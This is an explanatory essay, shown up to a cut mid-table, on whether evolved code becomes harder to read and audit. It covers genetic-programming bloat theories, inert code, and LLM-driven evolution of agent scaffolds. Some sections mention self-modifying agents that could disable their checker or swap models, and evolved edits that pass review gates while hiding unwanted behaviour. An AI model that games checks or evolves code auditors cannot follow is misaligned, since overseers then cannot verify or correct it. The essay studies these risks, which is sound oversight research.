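# Does code produced by evolutionary search become harder to read over generations?

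## What would it mean for evolved code to become illegible?

Evolutionary search makes changed copies of existing computer programs, runs each copy on a task, gives it a score (its fitness), and builds the next batch from the copies that scored well. Each repetition of this loop is a generation. In genetic programming (GP), the classical form of the method, the changes are random. Beadle (2009), in *Semantic and Structural Analysis of Genetic Programming*, credits Cramer with the first version of GP in its now usual format in 1985, and Koza with making it popular in 1992.

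People rarely look at the intermediate programs in an evolutionary search. Fitness normally depends only on a program's output, so two programs with the same outputs score equally, even if one is four tidy lines and the other is a page of tangled code. A human programmer usually picks a sensible way to write a procedure, and, as Beadle points out, that judgement is lost when a search checks only accuracy.

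Large language models (LLMs) now often write the changes, and the programs being evolved now include the software that runs AI agents, which someone may have to check before trusting it. It is reasonable to worry that this checking gets harder over generations, but "harder to read" covers several properties that can change independently, and the search loop shows why.

### One generation by hand

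GP usually stores a program as a tree. The expression x + 1 is a tree of three nodes, with the plus sign at the top and x and 1 as its leaves. A student project page, *Symbolic Regression of A Quadratic Polynomial*, illustrates the loop with only four programs. Two exchange parts, one mutates and one passes through unchanged.

Suppose the target is x² + x + 1, and the score is the total error at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2, where the right answers are 1, 1, 3 and 7. Low is good. Four random starting programs might do this:

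| Program | Outputs | Total error | Nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x·x + 1 | 2, 1, 2, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| x + 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 1 |
| x | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 10 | 1 |

Selection comes next. A common method draws a few programs at random and keeps the best of them, so good programs usually win but weak ones sometimes get through. Suppose four draws select x·x + 1 twice, x + 1 once and 2 once, which leaves the program x with no descendants.

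One copy of x·x + 1 goes into the next generation unchanged. The other undergoes crossover with x + 1, which swaps randomly chosen subtrees between the two parents. If the leaf 1 in x·x + 1 is swapped with the whole of x + 1, one child is x·x + (x + 1), which is the target and has error 0. The other child is the constant 1, with error 8. Mutation then replaces the program 2 with a random new subtree, say x + 2, whose error is 4. The run stops here because a program has met the target. A real run would repeat from the scoring step, often with thousands of programs.

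The programs grew from an average of 2.5 nodes to 4, and the best program grew from 5 nodes to 7. Crossover didn't change the total, because the two children have eight nodes between them, as their parents did. Of the six extra nodes in the population, mutation added two and selection added four, by copying a five-node program twice and dropping a one-node program. The growth was also useful, because the extra nodes in the best program brought its error to zero.

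### The same loop with a language model, and with an agent inside it

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version as a task with an executable evaluator, a store of candidate programs, one or more LLMs that write the edits, and a procedure that chooses which programs feed the next round. Only the variation step is really new. Instead of cutting programs at random, the search gives an LLM the parent's source code and context such as its score, and the LLM returns an edit or a complete rewrite. Pelleriti and colleagues sort the edits they observed into nine kinds, which range from retuning a constant to replacing the whole algorithm and include pruning and refactoring. Refactoring, which reorganises code while keeping its behaviour, has no counterpart among the standard random operators, so an LLM could in principle tidy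 the code during the search.

The runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected lasted 100 iterations each, but most iterations produced programs that were not ancestors of the final best one. That program's lineage, meaning its chain of parents back to the first program, had a median length of six on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming. A GP experiment may follow a population for 50 generations. Anyone who compares code growth in the two settings should count ancestors, not iterations, as generations, because 100 iterations can mean only four to six successive rewrites of the final program.

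The program in the loop can also be an agent's scaffold. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, define this (under the name "harness", which many papers prefer) as everything around the model's weights: prompts, control flow, tool interfaces, memory, and the management of what the model sees at each step. The model stays fixed. The generic loop runs the current scaffold on a set of tasks, condenses the results into feedback, has an LLM propose new scaffolds, and scores those on the same tasks. Then it applies this rule:

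*next scaffold = arg max Ŝ(H′), where H′ ranges over the current scaffold and the new candidates*

Ŝ is the average measured score over the tasks and repeated trials. The rule has no term for length, for complexity, or for whether anyone can follow the result. (The method that Xia and colleagues propose adds such constraints. The rule above is what they add them to.)

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which the agent edits itself. The system starts with one deliberately simple coding agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor that can only view or replace whole files. At each step the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a feature, and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it compiles and can still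 edit code. After 80 iterations, success on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. The gains came from features such as line-by-line viewing, several attempts per task, and another model call to choose among the attempts. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic", but they report no measurement of this.

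### Code that does nothing

Here is the winning program from the worked example, as it might look after some further evolution:

```
y = x * x + x + 1
z = 7 * y - x
return y + (x - x)
```

Nothing uses z, so deleting the second line changes no output. Deleting "+ (x - x)" changes no output either. Both are inert code, which can be removed without changing the program's behaviour. The GP literature calls such pieces introns, by loose analogy with biology. The rest is the effective code, which influences behaviour.

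In *Controlling Bloat*, Silva (2008) further divides inert code into inviable and unoptimised code. The line that computes z is inviable because the program ignores its result, so no change inside it can affect the output. The expression x − x is unoptimised. The program does use its value, and a small mutation to x − 1 would break the program. An ordinary code checker finds the unused variable at once, but a reader needs some algebra to spot the second kind, and may need a lot in a larger program.

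Silva defines bloat as an excess of code growth without a corresponding improvement in fitness, so identifying it requires knowing how a program changed over generations. If a lineage grows from one line returning x·x + x + 1 to the three lines above, and the error stays at zero throughout, that is bloat. The growth in the worked example was not bloat. Bloat appeared early in the field. By Silva's account, most of the evolved programs in Koza's 1992 book contained removable pieces, and Koza routinely simplified the final programs by hand. There are several competing theories of why bloat happens.

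Bloat can also include code that is not inert. Suppose a mutation adds "if x > 1000: return 0" to the program. The four test points never reach that branch, so fitness stays the same and the growth counts as bloat. But the branch is effective code because it changes the answer on some inputs. This should concern an auditor, because a hidden fault or unwanted behaviour would also leave fitness unchanged.

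### Four things to measure

Size is the easiest property to measure. Genetic programming researchers count tree nodes, and people working with LLM-written programs mostly count lines. One can also count tokens, the individual names, numbers and operators in the source text. There is no fixed conversion between these units, since one line can hold a forty-node formula, while comments add lines but no nodes. Papers on scaffolds often use "tokens" differently. Xia and colleagues, for example, track the number of tokens the model consumes while it works, which can be very high even for a ten-line scaffold if it calls the model twenty times.

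Measuring the share of inert code requires an experiment, usually ablation, in which the researcher removes a component, runs the program again, and sees whether anything changed. Ablation only tests the inputs the researcher runs, so on the four test points above it would wrongly mark the "x > 1000" branch as inert. Exact methods exist for small, restricted languages. Beadle converts evolved programs into a canonical form of their behaviour, so that two programs have the same form if and only if they do the same thing. No such procedure can exist for arbitrary Python, because program equivalence is undecidable in general.

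Structural complexity describes how the parts of a program connect. The standard measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It is calculated from a graph of the code, with blocks of instructions as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges. For a single function, the complexity is edges minus nodes plus two, which is the number of independent paths through it. Straight-line code scores 1, and each simple "if" or loop adds one. The three-line program above scores 1, with or without its inert code, and the extra branch would make it 2. The measure doesn't count dense arithmetic, and it gives a high score to a long list of simple cases that is easy to follow.

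The fourth quantity is the effort a person needs to understand the code, and the other three are at best proxies for it. Legibility is how easily a competent person can work out what code does and why. To measure it, researchers have to ask people to predict an output or explain a function, then record time and accuracy. Auditability is how reliably a person with limited time can find faults or unwanted behaviour. It differs from legibility because a reader may understand each line of a program and still miss what is wrong with it. The natural test is to plant known faults and count how many the person catches.

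*AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how these measures diverge. It examines Prism, a program that decides which graphics processors (GPUs) in a cluster should host which AI models. The human-written rule takes 45 lines and makes a single pass, putting each model on the least loaded GPU. Two LLM-driven systems, Engram and OpenEvolve, evolved replacements. Engram's runs to 456 lines and tries many orderings and placement rules, following each attempt with rounds of swapping. OpenEvolve's has only 66 lines. Both improved the benchmark score, so by that measure neither is a case of bloat.

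Zhou and colleagues read the programs by hand and found problems in both. The 66-line version multiplies a model's priority by its size, an assumption that appears nowhere in the stated objective. It also rescans all the other GPUs for every candidate, so its running time grows with the square of the number of GPUs. Each evolved program did worse than the original 45-line version on some workloads. This is one case, and the readers were specialists looking for weaknesses. Still, a line count would not have flagged the 66-line program, and noticing what was odd about it took someone who understood the rule's purpose.

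Large scaffolds are also hard to read because the code for a single behaviour can be scattered, which none of the usual counts capture well. A production scaffold may have hundreds of functions across many files, connected through shared state, and one behaviour can depend on several distant places. *Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavior localization" for finding every place in the code that implements a given behaviour, and argues that this takes human developers substantial time. The claim is plausible, but the paper's experiment did not test it on humans. It tested an LLM that planned edits, with other LLMs among the judges.

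### Why scaffolds are the case to worry about

A scaffold determines which tools an agent can call, what it remembers, and when it stops. Editing the scaffold can change what the agent can do without changing the model. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, notes that rules for AI self-improvement often depend on whether anyone has retrained the model, and argues that audits should also track changes to the scaffold.

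Some builders already restrict what the evolving agent can change. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the agent that evolves the scaffold can write only inside the scaffold's workspace. The component that checks results, the logs and the model settings are read-only, which prevents shortcuts such as disabling the checker or switching to another model. Each edit also comes with a written prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it may break, which is tested in the next round.

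Papers on scaffolds often use "auditability" to mean this kind of record-keeping. In *HarnessX* (2026), it means that every edit has a manifest and a rollback point. These records are useful, but they document changes one at a time, and *HarnessX* reports how this can fail. Its gate rejects any edit that breaks a previously solved task. On one benchmark, five edits of the same type passed the gate in a row, and the sixth brought a 14% drop because the earlier ones had been interacting too weakly to be detected. An auditor could have approved each of those edits without understanding the resulting program.

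The other reason to care about scaffolds is that people can read them. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them what the model will do. A scaffold is mostly code and plain-language instructions, so it is one of the few parts of an agent that people can check with ordinary code review. Evolution could make scaffolds too hard to review this way. Reading a scaffold will never be enough to predict what an agent will do, because the effect of a prompt depends on the model that receives it, and agents with long-term memory also change in other places. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which reverting an agent's visible identity did not restore its earlier behaviour.

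### The question, stated precisely

When a search selects on score alone, do programs become larger, more structurally complex and harder to read as a lineage lengthens, and does a larger share of their code have no effect? Are these increases greater than the gain in fitness would explain? If so, does a person auditing a later program miss more than they would have in an earlier one?

Evolved code can grow without becoming harder to audit. If all the added code is unused, like the line that computes z, a script can delete it before the audit begins. A program can also become harder to audit while barely growing, if it picks up assumptions that a reader has no way to reconstruct. The most direct test would take an early and a late program from one lineage, plant comparable faults in both, and give auditors equal time with each. Most of the available evidence is less direct and consists of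 node and line counts. The longest record comes from the trees of classical genetic programming.

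## Why do programs grow in genetic programming without getting better?

In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon used GP to search for a program that matches x⁴ − x² at ten points, which a tree of 11 nodes can do. He used a population of 50 and a size limit of a million nodes. Nine of his ten runs bloated. The trees deepened by about 2.4 levels per generation on average, and three runs ended early because they reached the size limit. Most generations didn't improve on the best program already found. In the tenth run, the population was stuck on a three-node program from generation 7 on.

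The growth also sped up. Langdon fitted a power law, in which mean length is proportional to the number of generations raised to some exponent. The exponent was about 1 between generations 12 and 50, which means programs grew at a constant rate. It was 1.9 over generations 12 to 400, and with that exponent, doubling the number of generations makes programs 3.7 times as long on average. Growth was slower on the 6-multiplexer, a task in which two input bits choose which of four other bits the program should return. The trees gained 0.6 levels per generation and the exponent reached only 1.5, but most programs still had more than 1,000 nodes by generation 90.

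Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, returned to the multiplexer problem and evolved programs for up to 100,000 generations. Some programs grew past 100 million nodes. In one run of 500 programs, the whole population had a perfect score by generation 312, but the trees kept growing for another 5,000 generations, with some long declines in size, until one reached that run's limit of a million nodes. Their effective code averaged 497 nodes. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019) also reports trees of millions of nodes on a curve-fitting task, with a population of 4,000 programs.

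### An accounting rule for program length

A population's mean length can rise in only two ways. Longer programs can have more offspring than shorter ones, or offspring can be longer than their parents. Price's equation, which George Price published in 1970 for biological selection, adds the two together:

*change in mean length = Cov(f, L) / f̄ + E(f × ΔL) / f̄*

L is a program's length, f is its fitness and f̄ is the mean fitness. ΔL is how much longer a program's offspring are, on average, than the program itself. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when longer programs tend to be fitter, and E is the average over the population. I call the two parts the selection term and the operator term.

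The equation assumes that a program's expected number of offspring is proportional to f. If a selection scheme doesn't make that number proportional to the program's score, f has to stand for the expected number of offspring instead.

*Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem* (Langdon and Poli) gives experimental evidence that Price's theorem applies to GP populations. *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) shows that the equation GP theorists already used for mean program size is directly related to the theorem, and derives a length penalty from this result.

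Here is a population of three programs:

| Length | Fitness | Expected share of the next generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2/9 |
| 20 | 4 | 4/9 |
| 30 | 3 | 3/9 |

Consider three programs with lengths 10, 20 and 30 and fitnesses 2, 4 and 3. Their mean length is 20 and their mean fitness is 3. If selection copies programs in proportion to fitness and nothing alters the copies, the new mean length is (10 × 2 + 20 × 4 + 30 × 3)/9 = 21.1. Price's equation gives the same answer. The covariance between length and fitness is 190/3 − 3 × 20 = 3.33, and dividing it by the mean fitness gives a rise of 1.11. The mean length rises because the shortest program is the least fit, even though the fittest program is only of average length.

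This growth doesn't last if selection just keeps copying the same three programs. The mean length peaks at 21.9 in the third generation and then falls back towards 20 as the best program takes over. For bloat to continue, something has to keep producing short programs that do badly or long programs that do well. The theories of bloat differ mostly on what produces them.

For standard subtree crossover, the operator term averages zero because one child gains whatever code the other loses. The f in the term weights each program by how often it serves as a parent, so the term is the average change in length over all crossovers, and the gains and losses cancel. Systems that keep only one child per crossover get the same result on average, provided they choose both parents and both cutting points by the same rules. The changes cancel only across the population, and a long parent still tends to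 have children shorter than itself, while a short parent tends to have longer ones.

Other operators need not add and remove code in equal amounts. Suppose an operator adds two lines to every program it edits, and all three programs have fitness 3. The covariance is zero, but the operator term is (3 × 2)/3 = 2, so the mean length rises from 20 to 22 lines in the first generation and reaches 120 after 50, even though no program ever has an advantage over another. With the original fitness values, both terms contribute, and the first generation adds 3.1 lines. An LLM that rewrites programs has no built-in balance between adding and removing code, so its operator term need not be zero.

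In standard GP, then, growth has to come through selection, so it should stop when selection ignores fitness, and it does. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) recounts Tackett's 1994 finding that average growth is proportional to selection pressure and that bloat disappears when the search disregards fitness. When Langdon switched selection off for many generations, mean tree size rose and fell, apparently at random. A population whose trees become tiny stays that way, because crossover between tiny trees can't rebuild large ones. These results don't distinguish between the main theories, though. Silva reviews six of them and notes that all six depend on selection for fitness.

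### Inert code as protection

Tackett attributed the growth to hitchhiking. In genetic algorithms, a useless piece of a solution can spread because it sits next to a useful one, and inert code might spread through GP populations in the same way. If this were the main cause, growth should stop once there are no better pieces left to spread, but in Langdon's multiplexer runs it continued for thousands of generations after every program had a perfect score. Hitchhiking also doesn't explain why programs grow rather than shrink, since a good program with very little inert code would be copied just as readily.

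The idea that inert code protects programs has lasted longer. Langdon traces it to Andrew Singleton. Most crossovers that change a program's score make it worse. Suppose a program has 10 nodes of effective code, and a cut in that code ruins the child four times out of five. With no inert code, 20% of its children work as well as it did. With 90 inert nodes added, only one cut in ten lands on effective code, so 92% of the children still work. The two programs have the same score, but the longer one leaves many more working descendants. Improvements are rare late in a run, so a child that scores the same as its parent is doing well.

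This advantage depends on how the search distributes its edits. The example gives each program one cut, whatever its length. If each node instead had an independent 1% chance of mutating, all 10 effective nodes would remain unchanged about 90% of the time, with or without the inert code. The theory can therefore be tested by checking whether extra length stops helping when each node mutates independently.

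*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) ran this test in a simulation where programs compete for limited computing time. In one configuration, successful programs executed only their first few instructions, so the rest of their code was inert. Longer programs did better than shorter ones with the same executed code when mutation could strike only once per program, but had no advantage when it could strike each instruction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the simulation is quite different from an ordinary GP run with trees and crossover.

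In 2002, Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn tested protection in GP itself using single-node mutations, which replace one operator or leaf with another. Such a mutation can damage a program but can't make it longer, so it adds nothing to the operator term. The mutations still increased growth, which suggests, as Silva reports, that programs grow in response to destructive operators.

Langdon's long runs show how well inactive code can protect programs from harmful changes. Large Boolean trees contain many subtrees whose output is the same for every input, and changes below such a constant usually have no effect. In the 500 generations after the whole population first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only below a constant. In a population of 500, about two children per generation had a change elsewhere, and on average 0.8 of them lost fitness, compared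 with 1.9 of the other 498. A change elsewhere was therefore about a hundred times as likely to do harm.

There are several objections. Tackett tried brood recombination, which creates many children from each pair of parents and keeps only the best. This makes crossover less destructive, so on the protection theory it should reduce growth, and it didn't. I don't think that test is clean,

 because keeping the best of each brood is also a form of selection for fitness, and Tackett himself found that stronger selection means faster growth. The two effects could have cancelled.

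Langdon found that his program trees grew at most quadratically, although people had predicted exponential growth by applying the protection argument to each successive generation. The argument explains why longer programs have an advantage, but not how fast they grow.

In *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, Luke (2000) stopped the spread of inviable code, a kind of inert code whose result the program ignores, and found that trees grew more. According to Silva, the procedure marked inviable regions and forbade crossover inside them, which removed any benefit of having them. The amount of inviable code fell considerably, but the trees kept growing, now through unoptimised code such as x − x. Luke concluded that a rise in inviable code is a result of tree growth, not its cause.

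For trees, the experiment rules out the simple version of the theory, in which programs grow because cuts that land in inviable code do no harm. It is weaker evidence against the idea that length protects a program in some way. Silva interprets the result to mean that inviable code gives this protection but unoptimised code doesn't, because a small change to unoptimised code can easily alter the program's result.

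### More long programs than short ones

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued that programs can bloat even if the extra code doesn't protect them. Their explanation, usually called "fitness causes bloat" or drift, is based on the number of possible programs of each length. The multiplexer task's four operators and six inputs can form 6 programs of one node, 144 of three nodes, 6,912 of five and 414,720 of seven. Above some threshold size, the proportion of programs with a given score hardly depends on length, so the number with that score rises about as steeply as the total.

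Once a search has trouble improving, selection removes programs worse than the current best and keeps those that equal it. Nearly all programs with that score are long, so an unbiased search among them will drift towards long ones. This argument doesn't depend on crossover or trees, so it should apply to any search over variable-length programs with a fixed scoring rule.

It also helps estimate how fast programs should grow. Large random binary trees have a typical depth of about 2√(πn), where n is the number of operators. A tree with 1,000 operators is about 112 levels deep, and one with 4,000 is about 224, so doubling the depth quadruples the size. Langdon had observed that depth increases by a roughly constant amount per generation. If the trees also keep the typical random shape, their size should grow no faster than the square of the number of generations. The exponent of 1.9 on the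 curve-fitting task is close to that limit, and both sets of runs moved towards the predicted shape.

The multiplexer's exponent of 1.5 needs another explanation. Langdon points to whole generations in which every program had the same score, so selection could not favor any of them. This fits the theory, but he offered it after seeing the result. He also measured the constant deepening rather than deriving it from the theory.

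Langdon observed neither growth under random selection nor populations settling into rare tree shapes, either of which would refute the drift explanation. The explanation's weak point is its assumption that the search moves without bias among programs of equal fitness. The greater number of long programs matters only if the operator reaches them in proportion to their number, and subtree crossover has its own biases.

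### What a cut removes

One of those preferences is Soule's removal bias. Suppose a program contains an inert branch of seven nodes. A crossover that changes only this branch can remove at most seven nodes, but the piece it inserts can be any size. Children that keep their parent's score this way therefore tend to be longer than the parent. Crossovers that remove a large piece offset this growth, as Price's equation requires, but the shorter children they produce are the most likely to have lost something important, so they do worse in the next round of selection.

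Soule proposed removal bias because protection couldn't explain all the growth he saw in three test problems from very different fields. Silva describes two versions of crossover that Soule used to separate the causes. The lenient version kept a child if it was at least as good as its parents, and otherwise kept a parent. Damaged children never entered the population, so protection had little benefit. Programs still grew substantially, though less than under standard crossover. The strict version kept only children better than their parents. This also excluded the neutral children that removal bias depends on, and growth was minimal.

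Luke objected that the strict version rejects so many children that the population consists mostly of copied parents, which might only delay the growth. In Soule's favour, mean fitness rose faster under the strict version than under standard crossover, so the search hadn't stalled. But this comparison is biased towards the strict version, because standard crossover lets damaged children into the population, and they lower the mean.

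A more direct test of removal bias is whether the damage from crossover increases with the size of the branch it removes and depends much less on the size of the branch it inserts. Soule and Heckendorn (2002) measured both and found that larger removed branches went with more damage, while the size of the inserted branch made little difference. They took this as support for removal bias and as evidence against drift, which gives no reason to expect such a difference. The support for removal bias seems safe, but the evidence against drift is weaker, because drift among equally fit programs could occur alongside removal bias.

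Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, proposed a more general explanation that doesn't require inert code. A change far from the root of a tree tends to affect the program's output less than a change near the root, so children with deep changes are more likely to survive. Larger parents have deeper places to make these changes. A deep change also removes only a small branch, so the surviving children tend to be bigger than their parents.

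Langdon's 2017 analysis shows why depth should matter in Boolean programs. An input to the multiplexer carries 64 bits of information across the 64 test cases, and combining two different inputs with AND leaves about 52 bits. Information can only be lost on the way up the tree, so a change at the bottom of a tall tree may disappear long before the root. Refuting Luke's theory would require finding that the depth of a change has no relation to its effect on fitness, or that growth continues unchanged when every program is cut at the same depths.

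The same analysis shows that removal bias was real in these runs but mattered less than the protective effect of size. In a typical run, Langdon collected 6,695 children that had lost fitness although both parents had a perfect score. Just over half were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, and 30% were larger, so the damaging crossovers tended to remove more code than they added. But 90% of those parents were smaller than the population average, by much more than the amount of code the crossover had removed. Most of the disadvantage therefore came from having a small parent.

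### A steady supply of tiny programs

Crossover changes the spread of program lengths in a population but not the mean. Suppose two parents have five nodes each, as in x·x + 1. The cut in the first parent falls at the root one time in five and takes the whole tree. The cut in the second parent falls on a leaf three times in five. So in 12% of crossovers, the first child is a single leaf and the second has nine nodes, which keeps their mean at five.

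Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, worked out where this leads when crossover acts for many generations without selection. For trees whose operators all take two inputs, the share of programs with n operators approaches

*Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ × pⁿ*

where C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n + 1, and the mean length of the population determines p. In one simulation, 100,000 trees started with exactly 31 nodes each. After 500 generations the mean had drifted to 27.3, which makes p about 0.397. The formula then puts 12.5% of the population at one node, 9% at three nodes and 7% at five. More than a quarter of the programs have five nodes or fewer, although the mean is above 27. The simulated sizes matched the formula closely. Poli and colleagues couldn't prove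 it in general, but a numerical check agreed to within 0.05%.

The crossover bias theory adds selection to this picture. A program of one or three nodes can't solve any problem of practical interest, so selection discards it in favour of a longer one, and the mean size rises. The next round of crossover produces more tiny programs, which selection also discards. The three-program example lacked this renewed supply of short, bad programs. It did appear in the opening section's worked generation, where the crossover that produced the target also produced the constant 1.

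If the theory is right, a population that starts with many tiny programs should bloat more easily than one that starts with more uniform sizes. Silva reports that experiments support this, and that the bias towards tiny programs is strongest when the mean tree size is low. The theory has since led to operator equalisation, a method that controls bloat by directly steering the distribution of program sizes.

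Crossover bias can't explain all bloat, because bloat also occurs in searches that don't use subtree crossover. Silva describes it as a problem for most progressive searches over variable-length solutions. Even in standard GP, the theory applies less well late in a very long run, because crossover between two trees of several hundred thousand nodes rarely produces a tiny one. Langdon found that the sizes in his evolved populations resembled the limiting distribution but differed significantly from it.

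Those late populations kept growing because a few unfit programs kept appearing. After generation 312 in the million-node run, a third of generations had no unfit program and 28% had just one. Filling the next generation of 500 took 1,000 tournaments of seven programs each, so a single unfit program would enter about 14 of them on average and lose. The unfit programs tended to be smaller than average, so their losses kept raising the mean size over thousands of generations. Crossover bias may therefore better explain the explosive early growth, and the protective effect of size may better explain the slow growth later. This is an inference from Boolean tasks alone, in which populations can converge unusually completely. In the curve-fitting runs of *Faster Genetic Programming*, some programs always scored below the best.

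### Which explanations stand

Researchers have not agreed on a single explanation for bloat. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still cites several for tree-based GP without choosing between them. These explanations are compatible, since all of them can contribute to the same covariance between program length and fitness.

It is well established that bloat under standard crossover requires selection for fitness and arises through differences in reproductive success between long and short programs. Among the proposed mechanisms, crossover bias has the firmest mathematical basis for ordinary subtree crossover. The drift argument has strong theoretical support and the widest scope, but it depends on how evenly an operator samples the space. Removal bias has been measured, and Luke's depth theory can also explain it. Protection occurs where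 edits to inert code are harmless and each program receives a fixed number of edits. It isn't enough to explain tree growth, and even in linear GP, where programs are lists of instructions, Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf identified neutral rather than destructive crossovers as the main cause of growth. Hitchhiking explains little that the other theories don't.

Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, observe that only a few studies have modelled bloat quantitatively, and that these rest on assumptions such as an infinitely large population. They analyse linear GP with an operator that adds or removes random instructions. They measure how many instructions separate a program from an optimal one, and show that the greatest possible loss of fitness rises linearly with that distance. At a given distance, adding an instruction is more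 likely than removing one to produce a better program, so selection retains more additions. This explains growth while the search can still find better programs, but it is less clear how it would explain the thousands of generations of growth that Langdon recorded after every program was perfect.

In *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) studied how much bloat can slow a search. They analysed a minimal form of genetic programming that uses only mutation, on two artificial test functions, without assuming in advance how large the programs would get. On one of these functions, MAJORITY, with n variables and a starting program of size T, the expected time with bloat control is of the order of T + n log n. Without bloat control, it is at most of the order of T log T + n(log n)³, so bloat slows the search by no more than logarithmic factors in this setting.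 Huang and colleagues point out that such test functions score a program by its contents without running it, so the result may not extend to real programs.

Most of these mechanisms depend on random edits. Removal bias and crossover bias arise when a search swaps randomly chosen subtrees, and protection requires that random edits often hit inert code. A language model reads the program before changing it, so these mechanisms may not apply to its edits. Price's equation still applies, but the operator term, which is zero for symmetric crossover, has to be measured.

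## How much evolved code does nothing, and is the rest readable once it is removed?

A program that has bloated to ten thousand instructions is no harder to audit than a short one if a script can strip out the extra code first. How much a script can remove depends on why the code does nothing. The program below uses eight lines to compute x² + x + 1, the target of the earlier worked example, though three would be enough. It is written in the style of linear GP, where instructions read and write a few numbered memory cells called registers. The input x starts in r1, the answer is the final value of r0, and the tests are still x = −1, 0, 1 and 2.

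```
1  r2 = r1 * r1
2  r3 = r2 - 7
3  r0 = r3 * r1
4  r2 = r2 + r1
5  r0 = r2 + 1
6  if r1 > 2 and r1 < 1:  r0 = r2 * 5
7  r0 = r0 + 0
8  if r1 > 1000:  r0 = 0
```

The assignment in line 6 never runs, because no number is both above 2 and below 1. Line 3 does run, but line 5 overwrites its result before anything reads it. That makes line 2 useless too, since only line 3 reads r3. Line 7 runs and the program uses its result, but adding zero changes nothing. Line 8 is the branch from the opening section, which none of the four tests reaches.

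*On Linear Genetic Programming* (Brameier, 2004) gives two definitions of inert code, and line 8 meets only the weaker one. Under the strict definition, an instruction is inert if it can't influence the output for any possible input, while under the weaker one it only has to leave the output unchanged on the tests. Code that is inert only in the weaker sense can hide unwanted behaviour, but it can also be a safeguard against some rare input.

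### Deleting code without running it

Overwritten code is the easiest to find. The method that Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf used goes through the program from the last line to the first, keeping a list of the registers whose contents still matter. The list starts with only the output register, r0. If an instruction writes to a register on the list, the method keeps the instruction and replaces that register on the list with the registers the instruction reads. If it writes to any other register, nothing later needs the result, so the method deletes the instruction. When an instruction follows an "if", its target stays on the list, because the instruction may not run and the program would then need the older value.

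| Line | Registers that matter after it | Register it writes | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | r0 | r0, sometimes | keep |
| 7 | r0, r1 | r0 | keep |
| 6 | r0, r1 | r0, sometimes | keep |
| 5 | r0, r1, r2 | r0 | keep |
| 4 | r1, r2 | r2 | keep |
| 3 | r1, r2 | r0 | delete |
| 2 | r1, r2 | r3 | delete |
| 1 | r1, r2 | r2 | keep |

A simple check for unused variables would have missed both deleted lines, because other lines read r3 and r0. The backward pass takes about as long as running the program on one test. Brameier's system therefore removes the inert instructions from a temporary copy of each program, scores the copy, and leaves the original in the population. If 63% of the instructions are inert, scoring runs about 2.7 times as fast.

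This version of the pass assumes that the program has no loops and no jumps over more than one instruction. It also checks only which registers an instruction names, not the arithmetic, so it keeps lines 6 and 7. Brameier calls the code that the pass removes "structurally inert". Program trees contain no structurally inert code, because every node connects to the root. Any inert code in a tree is inert because of what the operations compute, which is harder to detect.

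### Why some inert code always escapes

No procedure can find all the inert code in every program. An instruction that follows a loop is inert if the loop never ends, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell in every case whether a loop ends. Many GP systems avoid this problem because their programs have no loops and always finish. But Brameier points out that finding the shortest equivalent program is still impractical. For example, an instruction might run only when a complicated condition on true-or-false inputs holds. Proving it inert means proving that no combination of inputs meets the condition. Six inputs have only 64 combinations, but sixty have about 10¹⁸, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

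Algebraic simplification catches some of what the backward pass misses. It substitutes the instructions into one another until they form a single expression, then applies rules such as x + 0 = x. This removes line 7, and a rule about contradictory conditions also removes line 6. Apart from rounding, the simplified code gives the same output as the original for all inputs, so line 8 stays. Simplification can also shorten code that isn't inert. For example, a single instruction that adds 2 to r0 can replace two successive instructions that each add 1.

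Ablation needs no rules. Brameier describes a version that deletes one instruction, rescores the program, and restores the instruction only if the score changed. In the example, it deletes lines 6, 7 and 8, and together with the backward pass it leaves only lines 1, 4 and 5. But line 8 changes the answer when x is above 1000, so an auditor who reads the trimmed version while the original stays in use would miss the line that most needs attention.

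Deleting one instruction at a time also misses instructions that cancel each other out. If one line adds 5 to r0 and a later line subtracts 5, deleting either one changes the answer, but deleting both does not. Testing every combination of deletions would find all the removable code for a given set of tests, but a program of 200 instructions has more than 10⁶⁰ combinations. Comparing only total scores can also make working code look useless, because a deletion can change individual answers without changing the total, for instance if a classifier gets one case newly right and another newly wrong.

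### How large the inert share gets

Brameier measured programs that evolved mostly through crossover for 1,000 generations, with a limit of 200 instructions each. One task was to fit a hat-shaped surface, and another was to tell apart points on interlocking spirals. The first two rows below show averages over 100 of his runs, and the other rows show single programs from one of Langdon's long multiplexer runs.

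| Program | Length | Effective code | Share effective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brameier, hat-shaped surface | 180 | 67 | 37% |
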